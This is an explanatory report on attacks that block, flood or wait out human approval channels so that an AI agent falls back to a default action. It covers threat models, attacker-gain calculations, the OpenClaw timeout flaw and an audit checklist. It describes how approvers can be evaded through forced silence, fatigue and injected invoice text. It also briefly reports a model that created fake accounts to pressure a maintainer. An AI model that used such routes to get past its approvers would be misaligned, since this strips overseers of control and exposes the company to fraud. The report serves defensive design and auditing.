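# Attacks that block or flood human approval channels to force an AI agent's default

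## How an agent asks for approval, and what happens when nobody answers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can send an email, change a database or pay a bill. Companies often require agents to submit riskier actions to a person, who approves or rejects them. If the person doesn't answer within a set time, a rule written in advance determines whether the action goes ahead.

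Attacks on the approval channel exploit the rule for what an agent does when nobody answers. The adversary only has to keep the approver from answering, and the agent then takes the default action the adversary expected. The adversary doesn't need to steal the approver's password or persuade the approver to do anything.

Agents already handle payments. Coupa (2026), which makes software for managing company spending, reported that one of its agents ran 14 payment batches in its first five weeks in production, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The average batch had about 171 payments worth $1.4 million. The agent only prepares the batches. A person or a separate system must approve the release before money moves, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. Agents do more in a live pilot by BILL, Visa and Billtrust, where they start and complete payments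 of approved invoices, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers. Like the product described in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts, matches each invoice to a known supplier and drafts an entry for the accounts. On a Friday afternoon, an $18,000 invoice arrives in the name of a supplier the company has used for years, but with a new bank account. The agent matches the invoice to the supplier and proposes a payment.

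A rule then checks the proposal. At this company, any payment to a changed bank account needs a yes from the finance manager. This makes the finance manager the *approver*, the person whose decision the agent must wait for before a given action. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends writing the rule as ordinary deterministic code. If a language model made this check instead, text in the invoice could mislead it into treating the payment as low-risk, and nobody would ask the finance manager.

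*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for company software in which the system saves a complete snapshot of the proposed action, sends a request to the approver and suspends that line of work. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the snapshot and resumes from the same point, so the amount and the account cannot change between the request and the payment.

In one arrangement that AWS describes, the workflow issues a token, a code that identifies the paused task, and sends it to an approval application through a message queue, an email or a web call. The application shows the request to a human reviewer and returns the decision with the token. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lists what the reviewer should see: the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions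 so far.

The *approval channel* is everything between the agent's request and the approver's answer: the queue, the notice, the device and the reply path. For the finance manager, these might be a server, an email, a phone and a button, and all four have to work.

The *timeout* is how long the system waits for an answer, here four hours. The *default* is what the agent does if no valid answer arrives in that time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing agents in large organisations, an action such as a high-value transaction continues if approved and terminates if rejected. A timeout either terminates the action or puts it on hold, depending on what the organisation has configured. AWS suggests sending a timed-out request to a second reviewer or to management before the default applies.

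In older engineering terms, a system *fails open* if it lets an action go ahead when nobody can complete the check, and *fails closed* if it stops the action. If the invoice agent fails open, $18,000 goes to the new account on Friday evening. Termination and a hold both count as failing closed because both stop the payment, but a hold lets the finance manager return to it on Monday.

Written standards are less firm than one might expect about denying an action when an approval request times out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do as they run, forbids failing open (letting the action proceed) when an action has paused for more context or validation and the time runs out. For an action awaiting human approval, it only recommends denial on timeout. It also requires the action to block until a decision arrives, so allowing it on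 timeout would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. Still, the explicit ban does not cover human approval, where a ban matters most.

### Why there is a default at all

The agent could instead wait until someone answers. Both AWS pages list approval workflows without timeouts among the common design errors, because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. If the finance manager is away for two weeks, the supplier isn't paid during that time, and nothing prompts anyone else to check.

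How much work stalls depends on how the agent is designed. Under the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the agent can work on other tasks while a request is pending and pick up the answer when it arrives. AARM holds back the actions that depend on the paused one and lets independent actions proceed. A well-built invoice agent without a timeout would therefore hold up one payment and the actions that depend on it, while the rest of the day's run went through. That is less disruption than the AWS wording suggests, but the supplier still isn't paid, and unanswered requests pile up.

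Some builders reject timeouts anyway. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions that go into a harness, the program around a language model that runs its tools and asks the user for permission. Joshi objects that a timeout followed by a denial "answers for the person", and holds that nothing may answer an approval request automatically while the harness runs. But without a timeout the work can stall, and a reminder only makes the person more likely to notice the request. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested on this point wait without a limit. This is a small sample from one developer, but it suggests that endless waiting is common.

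The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different users in mind. Waiting suits a programmer who has gone to lunch and will return to the same screen. For work that starts with nobody present, such as a scheduled job, Joshi wants the harness to immediately refuse anything that needs a person and report that nobody is there. That amounts to failing closed with a timeout of zero. An invoice agent falls between these cases, because its approver is usually at work and suppliers expect payment by a certain date. It needs a timeout, so somebody has to decide what the agent does when the timeout expires.

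Whoever sets an agent's approval rules should assume that an adversary will learn them. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks by the company's own red team (staff who attack systems to test them), reports that agents sometimes disclose the logic that triggers a request for consent. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on system details of this general kind, which the team often got just by asking the agent.

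### How an adversary brings silence about

*Forced silence* is a missing answer that an adversary has brought about or waited for. There are three main ways to get one.

The adversary can block the request before it reaches the finance manager's phone, or block the manager's "no" before it reaches the agent. In the first case, the manager may be at a desk, rested and willing to refuse the payment, but unaware of the request.

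*Flooding* leaves the channel working and uses it up. It means sending so many requests that the approver cannot give each one proper attention before its timeout. An invoice agent is exposed to this by its nature, since its job is to read mail from outside the company. Microsoft's Payables Agent processes up to 100 emails a day. As an illustration, if each of those produced one request and each request deserved five minutes, the approver would have more than eight hours of reading to do, and with a four-hour timeout about half of the requests would expire first if they all arrived together. (Microsoft's product would leave those invoices as drafts, because it never posts one without explicit human approval.)

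The last way, which takes the least effort, is to choose an hour when nobody is on duty. The adversary sends one ordinary-looking invoice late on a Friday and waits for the timer to run out, while the whole approval channel works as designed.

In all three cases, the agent has only a request with no answer, which is also what it would have if the approver were stuck in a long meeting. A default that reacts only to the missing answer therefore treats an attack and a long meeting alike, so its designer has to consider what it would do if an attacker had caused the silence.

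A flood can also work by wearing down the approver, who may start approving requests without reading them to keep up with the queue, and so approve one that should have been refused. Microsoft's red team found that bypassing human approval was the failure it exploited most consistently, and one route was approver fatigue from repeated requests.

The attacker's two possible results call for different defences. When a tired approver says yes, the agent has a valid answer and never uses the default, so changing the default from open to closed doesn't help. When nobody reviews a request, the timeout and the default determine the outcome, even if the approver has made no mistake. Unreviewed requests are the main subject here, and tired approvers matter mostly because a single flood can produce both results and a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a longer timeout gives the approver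 more time for each request but also lets more requests accumulate.

### What the security literature says about the threat

The best-known catalogue entry is mostly about approver fatigue. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as threat T10 in *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025). A "human in the loop" is a person whose decision a system waits for. The entry describes attackers who exploit the system's dependence on human oversight by causing more requests for intervention than people can keep up with, which leads to rushed approvals, reduced scrutiny and "systemic decision failures".

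OWASP illustrates the threat with three scenarios. In one, an attacker tampers with the interface to hide critical information from the reviewer. In another, too many tasks and artificial time pressure wear reviewers down until they approve things they should not. In the third, an attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies so that people lose confidence in their own checks. All three target the approver's judgement. The entry doesn't cover timeouts or what happens to requests that nobody gets to, although the flood of tasks it describes would leave many requests unanswered.

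The countermeasures have the same gap. OWASP advises ranking the review queue by risk, automating low-risk approvals, spreading work across reviewers and limiting how many notifications agents can generate. These are reasonable ways to reduce reviewer fatigue. But if the system drops notifications over the limit and the agent fails open, an attacker could use up the limit with junk requests, so that the request that matters expires without any reviewer being notified.

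*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) is a threat taxonomy written in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. It lists approval fatigue as one threat and has a separate entry for the "Time-Based Default Exploit for Critical Decisions". In this exploit, attackers look for approval timeouts that let an action execute automatically, then submit high-risk requests during gaps in reviewer coverage. The examples are a Friday request with a two-hour timeout, which executes before anyone reviews it on Monday; requests timed to exploit an international organisation's time zones; and mass flooding of reviewers. The entry adds that when multi-agent systems spread requests across several reviewers, each may assume that another will catch the problem.

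Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting requests that time out, setting timeouts in proportion to the risk, requiring more than one approver, escalating to someone else, and detecting submissions with suspicious timing. Throughout their entry, they assume that the adversary wants the action to happen. That assumption fits the fraudulent invoice, and at least one real agent has had a timeout that defaulted to approval. They don't consider an adversary who wants to stop a legitimate payment and would benefit from rejection on timeout.

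The entry is also weak evidence about how often adversaries try this or how often they succeed, and it estimates neither. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI draft about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, then had experts check them. In the first round, one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI judged whether each threat was plausible and technically accurate. This process can show that a threat makes sense and give it a name, but it did not involve attacking a working approval channel or counting real incidents.

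## Working out what an attacker gains from silence

The threat catalogue by Nguyen and colleagues gives no frequencies, so a company cannot look up how likely an attack on its approval channel is. It can still ask, for each action that needs human approval, who would benefit if nobody answered. This is a narrower version of "What can go wrong?", the second of OWASP's four questions for any threat analysis. Who benefits can differ from one action to the next, even within the same agent.

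When the invoice agent asks to pay $18,000 into a new bank account, a fraudster profits if silence leads to payment. The same fraudster profits if silence leaves a supplier's record active after the agent has asked to freeze it because the new bank details look wrong. A fraudster gains nothing from an ordinary payment to an honest supplier, but someone who wants to damage the company might want that request to expire.

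### Who the attacker might be

In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analysed human oversight as if it were a computer application and searched it for weak points. The adversaries they list include criminals who want a ransom, foreign governments attacking critical infrastructure, bribed or coerced staff, and AI agents that try to evade their overseers. They also describe attackers overloading the oversight staff's network, which stops staff from intervening if they work at a distance from the AI system. Because all of this is reasoning about a generic design, it helps in listing adversaries but not in ranking them by likelihood.

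When setting a default, it helps to know how easily each adversary can cause silence and what they want from it.

An outsider usually has no account on the company's systems, but can use prompt injection, which means putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an invoice or on a web page, and hoping the agent treats it as an instruction. This helps the outsider because the agent has rights that the outsider lacks, a weakness that OWASP lists as "confused deputy". The outsider can also choose when to do this, and an automatic out-of-office reply may be enough to show when the approver is away.

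An attacker inside the organisation may already know the rota, the length of the timeout and the default, and may even be the approver. If the agent pays when nobody answers, a bribed finance manager can let a false invoice through by ignoring the notification, without leaving a record of having approved it. Honest people often miss notifications too. A bribe for silence would therefore probably cost less than a bribe for approval, and the silence would be harder to investigate afterwards.

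Other companies supply the model, the agent's tools, and the service that carries notices to the approver's phone. Ditz and colleagues consider attackers who use this supply chain to plant a hidden weakness in the model. For forced silence, the messaging service is the more direct concern, because a dishonest employee there, or an intruder, could hold back one notice and let all the others through. The company's routine tests of the channel would still succeed.

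The agent itself can also be the adversary. Injected instructions may have taken it over, or it may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts during a security test to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The model was seeking approval, so the incident is evidence that an agent may pressure the person who makes a decision, but it tells us nothing about forced silence. An agent that tried to force silence would be well placed to do so, because it writes the requests and, unless something outside it sets limits, also decides how many to send and when. The timer and the default have to run in software that the agent cannot change.

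### Why the agent cannot simply detect the attack

An agent cannot always distinguish forced silence from a slow or absent approver, so it cannot rely on a stricter rule that applies only when it detects an attack. Some attacks leave clues, such as an error from the mail server or 300 requests in ten minutes. But an attacker who waits for Friday evening or intercepts a single notice leaves no such trace.

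Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of computers that must agree on a single yes or no by exchanging messages. The system is *asynchronous*, which means that messages can take any length of time, the computers can run at any speed, and they share no synchronised clocks. A computer waiting for a message therefore cannot tell whether the sender has stopped for good or is only very slow.

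Fischer and colleagues proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision in such a system if even one computer may stop without warning. Their proof begins with a state in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of delivering the messages keeps both possible forever. Bad timing alone can therefore prevent a decision, even if nobody forges or destroys a message.

The theorem by Fischer and colleagues concerns a group reaching agreement, whereas an approval has one person deciding and one agent waiting. It also excludes timeouts, which approval systems have, and an agent with a four-hour timeout will always reach some outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an agent can't cope with a missing approver. Fischer and colleagues assumed from the start that a dead computer can't be told from a slow one, and they noted that their result leaves room for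 practical solutions. Approvals have the same ambiguity in a worse form, because the theorem assumes that every message to a working computer eventually arrives, while a notice to a phone may never arrive.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how much a group of computers could do with a failure detector that is sometimes wrong. In one version, each computer regularly announces that it is alive. If an announcement is late, the others add that computer to a list of suspects, though it may still be running. If the announcement then arrives, they remove the computer from the list and wait longer next time.

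Chandra and Toueg proved that a group with a working majority can still reach agreement this way even if the detector never stops making mistakes, as long as it eventually detects every real crash and eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer. If the detector doesn't meet those conditions, the group may never decide, but its members never make contradictory decisions.

That work assumes that computers may crash but otherwise follow the protocol, and that nobody tampers with the messages. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), Castro and Liskov added an attacker and warned that, in systems that rely on timing for correctness, the attacker could delay a healthy computer or its messages until the others labelled it faulty and excluded it. This is generally easier than taking the computer over. In their design, delays can hold up the work but cannot make the result wrong,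 as long as fewer than a third of the computers are faulty.

An approver whom the system treats as absent is like that excluded computer. If the agent then pays, the payment goes through only because a reply was delayed. Applied to approvals, Castro and Liskov's principle is that an action may be delayed when nobody replies, but should never be approved for that reason. This suits payments, where a hold over a weekend usually does little harm. It helps less when the delay itself does the damage, such as when an intruder is already inside the network.

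In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, a person's approval or rejection can settle a suspended action, and so can an expired timeout. An attacker who can make timeouts expire therefore has some control over the decision, and the designer can work out what the attacker gains from it.

### A test for the default

A default is *robust* if an attacker gains no more by forcing silence than by submitting a request that is properly reviewed. Review is the baseline because approvers also make mistakes, and fraud they would have approved anyway shouldn't count against the default.

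The figures in this example are invented. An attacker sends a false invoice for $50,000. An approver who reviews it properly still passes it 5% of the time, so the invoice is worth 5% of $50,000 to the attacker, or $2,500 on average. Suppose the attacker can force silence 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases the approver reviews the invoice, which contributes 30% of $2,500, or $750. What the attacker gains from the silent cases depends on the agent's default.

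| What the agent does on silence | Gain through silence | Gain through review | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No silence: the approver reviews every request | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Pays the invoice | $35,000 | $750 | $35,750 |
| Refuses the invoice | $0 | $750 | $750 |
| Pays at most $500 and holds the rest | $350 | $750 | $1,100 |

Paying by default fails the test because forcing silence multiplies the false invoice's value to the attacker by about 14. Refusing by default passes, and so does the $500 cap, at least for this one invoice.

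The 5% and the 70% reflect that real approvers make mistakes and aren't always available. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, objects that people who evaluate approval rules tend to assume a perfect reviewer who is always available. The 70% is much harder to estimate than the 5% because it depends on the attacker's skill and luck, but the test doesn't need it. Let V be what the action is worth to the attacker, p the chance that the approver passes it, q the chance of forcing silence, and D what the attacker gets from the default. A reviewed request is worth pV, and a request with an attack on the channel is worth qD + (1 − q)pV. The difference is q(D − pV), which is positive only when D is greater than pV.

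A default therefore passes if it gives the attacker no more than review would on average, whatever the chance of forcing silence. In the illustration, that limit is $2,500. The 70% chance of forcing silence affects how much the company loses under a bad default, but the default would still fail if the chance were only 10%.

The threshold depends on the quality of the review. If the approver passed 40% of false invoices, a default of paying out $20,000 would meet the test, but mainly because the review was so weak. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on recent security incidents involving agents, warns of reviewers who routinely confirm what the agent recommends without examining it. To estimate p, a company has to measure what share of false requests its approvers pass. It can't use their overall approval rate, because most requests are genuine.

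#### How attackers adapt to the rule

A company that refuses by default should expect to lose an average of $2,500 per fraudulent invoice, not the $750 in the table. An attacker who knows the rule will leave the channel alone and send the invoice on a Tuesday morning, when it is worth the full amount. An attacker who has already forced silence can resubmit each expired invoice until somebody reads it, which also brings the average back to $2,500 but no higher. A robust default therefore removes the reason to attack the channel, but reducing fraud losses below $2,500 takes better review.

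Flooding complicates this because it can also wear down the approver. Suppose the approver then passes 20% of false invoices instead of 5%. Even if the default is to refuse, the attacker gains an average of $3,000 (30% of $10,000), compared with $2,500 under proper review. With these figures, flooding is worthwhile for the attacker once the pass rate rises above about 17%.

A more serious weakness of the cap is that it applies to each invoice separately. If the attacker sends 100 such invoices and the agent pays $500 on each one that expires, up to $50,000 can leave without review. Seventy percent of that is $35,000, the same amount that the default of paying gave away on the single invoice. The attacker doesn't need large invoices either. A hundred invoices for $500 each would bring in $2,500 on average if the approver checked them all, but $35,750 under the cap, because the agent would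 pay each expired invoice in full.

The cap therefore has to cover the total of all unreviewed payments, across every supplier and account, over a stated period. With a cap of $500 a week, the attacker would gain at most $500 from the 100 small invoices through silence in that week, plus $750 through review.

Even a total cap doesn't strictly pass the test. An attacker who knows the cap can send one $500 invoice a week, worth an average of $25 under review and $357.50 when silence works 70% of the time. Any default that pays something unreviewed has this flaw. But the total cap does limit the loss, here to $26,000 a year if the attack succeeds every week, and a company may reasonably accept that to avoid delaying small bills.

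### What the attack costs

The figures so far leave out the cost of the attack. If the agent pays by default, forcing silence raises the attacker's average gain from $2,500 to $35,750, so the attack is worth attempting at any cost below $33,250. A sizeable bribe could fall within that limit. If the agent refuses by default, forcing silence lowers the average gain by $1,750, so the attacker has no reason to try it even for free, unless the flood also wears down the approver.

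These costs don't reliably protect a weak default. Blocking a company's messages may be difficult and expensive, but waiting until the approver goes home costs nothing, and most approvers are off duty for more hours than they are on. Attackers can also spread a cost over many requests. If blocking the channel for one weekend costs $10,000 and 20 false invoices expire in that time, the attacker spends $500 per invoice.

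The risk of discovery probably matters more to many attackers than the expense. An approver who rejects a false invoice may call the supplier or the police, but if the invoice expires, perhaps nobody ever looks at it. Silence is then safer for the attacker as well as more profitable, which is a good reason for the company to have a person look at expired requests later, even those the agent has refused.

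### Attackers who want nothing to happen

The fraudster with the false invoice needs the agent to act. Other attackers want to stop the agent from doing something it would otherwise have done, so they benefit if its default is to refuse.

Suppose that a different agent monitors the company's network and asks permission to disconnect a server that an intruder seems to control. Suppose also that the intruder will make $50,000 if the server stays connected over the weekend, that an approver would wrongly refuse to disconnect it 5% of the time, and that the intruder can force silence 70% of the time. These figures match the invoice example, but here the attacker benefits from a refusal instead of an approval. If the agent leaves the server connected when nobody answers, the intruder gains $35,750 on average. If it disconnects the server, the average gain is $750, ignoring whatever the intruder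 takes while the timer runs. Failing closed, which here means leaving the server connected, is therefore the weaker default, although it protected the company from the false invoice.

An attacker who blocks or floods an approval channel has less work to do than a fraudster, who has to get a convincing false request into it. The attacker only needs the company's own genuine request to go unanswered.

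A longer timeout also benefits some attackers more than others. A fraudster gains nothing from a false payment until it goes out, so a longer timeout doesn't help. But an intruder who copies data worth $1,000 an hour gains $4,000 during a four-hour timeout, before any default applies. An approver who answered in ten minutes would have limited the gain to about $170. So the timeout can fail the test even when the default would pass it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* uses the term "intervention latency" for a related problem, in which an agent can reach an outside target before an alert, a reviewer's decision and the stop mechanism take effect. In that case the agent itself is already causing the harm, and each minute without an answer lets it continue.

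Chandra and Toueg's method of lengthening the timeout after each false alarm works well when no computer is malicious, but it would be risky here. An attacker who wants inaction could deliberately delay the approver's answers, and each delay would lengthen the next timeout.

Some actions attract both kinds of attacker. A request to pay a changed bank account may be a fraud, or it may be a real bill from a supplier who has switched banks, which a rival or an extortionist could want to go unpaid. The designer has to run the test once for each attacker and compare the results. For most payments, refusing is the better default, because a fraudster gets the whole sum at once and may be impossible to trace by Monday, while the harm from a late payment builds slowly and the company can usually repair it with an apology and a late fee. For the server, disconnecting is the better default, because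 an intruder gains more every hour and the company can reconnect a healthy server on Monday.

An attacker's gain from inaction is often hard to express in dollars. A foreign government that wants a power company's safety measures to lapse, for example, isn't looking for profit. In such cases the designer can use the company's loss in place of the attacker's gain. This may overstate what a thief would earn, since thieves often destroy more than they take, but it is about right for an attacker who wants to do damage.

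## Finding out what the agent does today when nobody answers

To apply the test to an existing agent, a company needs to know D, what an attacker gets when nobody answers. It can't take D from its policy document, because the policy may require the agent to refuse while an error handler, a forgotten setting or a second agent lets the action go ahead. An attacker who knows of several such paths will use the most profitable one, so the company has to find them all.

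### The OpenClaw timeout flaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's computer and can carry out commands there. The user can require approval for some commands and put others on an *allowlist*, which lets them run without asking. Some commands contain a short program in their own text. The tool that runs such a program may be on the allowlist because the user uses it every day, but it will run a harmful program just as it would a harmless one. With an optional strict setting on, these commands need explicit approval even if the tool is on the allowlist.

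OpenClaw also has a default for unanswered requests, which its developers call the fallback. Before version 2026.4.8, the fallback could let through commands that the strict setting reserved for explicit approval, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software weaknesses. The flaw, CVE-2026-42423, belongs to the class "Not Failing Securely", the catalogue's term for failing open.

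The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 7.7 under version 4.0, both rated high. Both scores assume that the attacker needs only low privileges and that the user does nothing. For most flaws, the second assumption means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but here the user's inaction allowed the command to run.

The flaw became public on 8 April 2026, and VulnCheck published the catalogue entry on 28 April. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", meaning no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. This is mildly reassuring, but the assessment covers only the first three weeks, and a command that ran after a timeout could easily look like any other command in a user's logs.

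OpenClaw's notice, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33674 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), credits a researcher known as zsx and the group KeenSecurityLab with reporting the flaw. The developers checked the fix with regression tests, which a project reruns to catch old faults if they return. The notice lists versions up to 2026.4.2 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-42423* (2026) lists every version before 2026.4.8. Upgrading to 2026.4.8 or later avoids the affected versions on both lists.

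GitLab also repeats that the notice covers OpenClaw only as one user's local assistant, not as a service shared by several customers. A company that runs a shared agent with a similar fault should therefore assess its own exposure rather than rely on the 7.5 score.

#### Two sensible settings, one unsafe result

Each setting was reasonable on its own. The strict setting made sure that a person saw the riskiest commands, and the permissive fallback kept the assistant working while its owner was away. But when both applied to the same request, the fallback could override the strict setting in the affected versions.

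An invoice agent could have the same fault. Suppose an older rule, written a year before the one on changed bank accounts, lets the agent pay known suppliers if nobody answers within four hours. The $18,000 invoice falls under both rules. If the agent applies the older rule when the timer runs out, it pays the invoice, although neither rule's author wanted that.

Reviewing settings one at a time won't reveal this kind of fault. OpenClaw's current documentation lists three values for which commands may run, three for when to ask, three for the fallback, and an on-off switch for the strict setting. That makes 54 combinations for one agent on one machine. An auditor needs to test only the combination in use, with a request that falls under the strictest rule.

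### How OpenClaw's fallback changed in 2026

The fallback has three values. "Deny" blocks the command. "Allowlist" runs it only if it is on the owner's allowlist. If the owner has chosen prompts only for commands missing from the list, "allowlist" usually has the same effect as "deny", because any command that causes a prompt is not on the list. The two differ more when the owner wants a prompt for every command. "Full" was the permissive value, and until at least June the documentation defined it simply as "allow".

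In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, it denied requests that expired, according to Clawdbot's *exec approvals*. The April edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a no-approval mode, nicknamed "YOLO", as "now the default host behavior". In that mode, OpenClaw runs ordinary commands without asking, and the fallback is "full".

The May edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists two different defaults for when the approval screen is unavailable. One passage lists "deny", but a later table of the settings that apply "unless you tighten it explicitly" lists "full". Someone who had switched prompts on and left the fallback alone couldn't have told from the page which applied. The page also describes the fallback only for cases where no approval screen is reachable. It doesn't cover requests that reach the screen and expire there, which the April flaw involved.

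In June the developers removed the contradiction. If the owner doesn't set the fallback, it is "deny", and the June edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* tells owners who want "full" to set it explicitly. This protects people who never think about the setting, who are probably most users.

The November edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* now explicitly applies the fallback to prompts that time out. It also narrows the meaning of "full", which adds no restriction of its own but leaves allowlist limits and requirements for explicit approval in force. The April edition did not state this priority.

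A fallback of "deny" protects only the actions that the agent asks about. On the user's own machine, OpenClaw's documented default is to run commands without a list or ordinary prompts, and the owner has to turn on the strict setting. Even then, some sessions with full permissions skip the approval check. An auditor who saw only "fallback: deny" could wrongly conclude that the agent fails closed, because the setting doesn't show how seldom the agent asks for approval.

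### What other agents and tools do

Cloudflare, which sells cloud services for building agents, lets the developer decide what an agent does when nobody answers. Its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait months for approval without keeping the agent running. The developer sets the timeout, seven days in the examples, and writes the code for what happens next. In the example on timeouts, the code reports an error and stops if no approval arrived.

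The same page opens with a simpler example, an expense claim, which lacks that check. The code waits up to seven days for approval, then logs the approver's name and processes the expense. If an expired wait returns nothing, which is the behavior the timeout example is written for, code copied from the expense example would pay every expense that nobody reviewed. If an expired wait raises an error instead, the expense example is safe and the check in the timeout example is unnecessary. A developer can find out which happens by setting a one-minute timeout in a test copy and leaving the request unanswered.

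The error message in the timeout example includes the words "escalating to manager", but the code then stops without contacting a manager. A separate example schedules an escalation after 24 hours, but the escalation only writes a line to a log, as a placeholder for the developer to replace. An auditor who trusted the log would wrongly believe that a manager had the request.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts network controls around an OpenClaw agent. When the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on an approved list, NemoClaw holds the connection until the operator responds, according to NVIDIA's promotional page *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026). A company that uses both programs therefore has two approval systems around one agent, and only OpenClaw's, which covers commands, refuses a request when nobody answers.

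| Product | What happens when nobody answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, fallback left at its default | Blocks the command | Refuses |
| OpenClaw, scheduled job with no approval screen connected | Blocks the command at once | Refuses |
| OpenClaw, fallback set to "full" | Runs the command unless the allowlist or an explicit-approval rule prevents it | Proceeds |
| Cloudflare, workflow approval | Follows whatever the developer wrote; the timeout example stops with an error | Leaves it to the developer |
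| Cloudflare, approval inside code that a model wrote | Keeps the action pending until an expiry time that the developer configures | Waits, up to a limit |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | Holds the network connection | Waits |
| Microsoft's Payables Agent | Leaves the invoice as a draft | Waits |
| Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested | Keep the request open without a limit | Waits |

None of these products now proceeds after an unanswered request unless its owner or developer sets it up to do so. That is encouraging, but the selection is small, and everything in the table except Joshi's tests comes from vendors' documentation. OpenClaw's documentation described a timeout as a denial in January, but by April researchers had found a case in which a timeout allowed the command.

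### Where silence can turn into permission

The safest way to search is to start from the action and work backwards. For the invoice agent, the auditor finds every piece of code that can release a payment and checks what must be true before that code can run. The only acceptable conditions are a recorded, unexpired approval of that particular payment or a default that the company chose deliberately. Starting from the approval request would reveal only the paths that the designers already had in mind.

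The auditor can test the most obvious case, an expired timer, by letting a harmless request time out. The auditor should then check the bank account or the accounting system for the result, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

An unreachable approval screen needs a separate test, since different code may handle it. Unlike requests from ordinary jobs, OpenClaw's requests from scheduled jobs go only to connected approval apps, never to chat channels, and are refused at once if no app is connected. An owner who approves requests by chat during the day would never see one from a nightly job. The request fails closed, but the owner may take weeks to notice that the job isn't running.

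A crash in the program that sends approval notices can be more dangerous than a late answer. The system may never record the request, and careless code can then run the action as if it needed no approval because no request is pending. OpenClaw handles a related failure well by denying the command and reporting the reason when the database that holds its approval policy is unavailable. The auditor should look for the same behaviour wherever the approval check depends on another service.

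After a request expires, the agent may try again with a smaller amount or a different tool that needs no approval. If it sends a new request instead, the approver may approve both the old and new requests, releasing two payments. OpenClaw rejects late approvals once the original task has closed, and won't accept a one-time approval twice. An approval given just before the deadline stays valid for a short handover period. Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has also replaced old alerts when a request expires, so that people don't try to answer them.

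After an approval, Cloudflare reruns model-written code from the beginning, but takes the results of completed steps from a log instead of repeating them. A payment agent that restarted without such a log could pay the earlier invoices in a batch twice.

A *subagent* is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, and it may have its own settings. OpenClaw stores the fallback separately for each agent and each machine, and its shortcut for changing the whole policy works only on the local machine. An owner could therefore set the main agent's fallback to "deny" but leave a subagent on another machine at "full". In workflows that don't wait for the result, OpenClaw doesn't report denials to subagents or scheduled jobs, so a subagent may get no notice that its command never ran.

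An old approval can also override a stricter rule, as the fallback did in the April flaw. If a manager once chose "always allow", later requests go through even when nobody is watching, and the agent may now be doing more than the manager meant to approve. For a scheduled job, OpenClaw ties the grant to the exact command, folder and environment, and cancels it if someone substantially changes the job's definition. The grant has no end date by default, so the auditor should read the list of active grants, which also shows how often the agent has used each one.

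### The audit checklist, filled in for the invoice agent

The company, settings and results below are invented. The approval rule and timeout are the same as before, and the written default is to refuse. A subagent handles invoices in foreign currencies. The auditor works in a test copy of the system with the same settings as the real one, and each test payment sends $1 to an account the company owns.

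| Question | How to check | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ask at all? | Propose a payment to a changed account | Pass: it asks |
| What happens when the timer expires? | Leave the request alone for four hours | Pass: it refuses |
| What if no approval screen is reachable? | Sign every approver out, then propose a payment | Pass: it holds the payment, then refuses |
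| What if the notifier crashes? | Stop the email service, then propose a payment | **Fail:** it pays, because the code treats the email error as "no approval needed" |
| Can a retry or a late yes release the payment? | Let a request expire, let the agent try again, then approve both requests | **Fail:** it pays twice |
| Do subagents follow the same rule? | Repeat the tests with a foreign-currency invoice | **Fail:** the subagent pays after 30 minutes under an older setting |
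| Can the default override a stricter rule? | Let one request expire under each rule that requires a yes | Pass: it refuses every time |
| Which standing approvals are active? | List each one with its owner, scope and end date | Pass: two, both for fixed monthly bills |
| Does the log show why each payment went out? | Look up the test payments | **Fail:** approved and unanswered payments both appear as "completed" |

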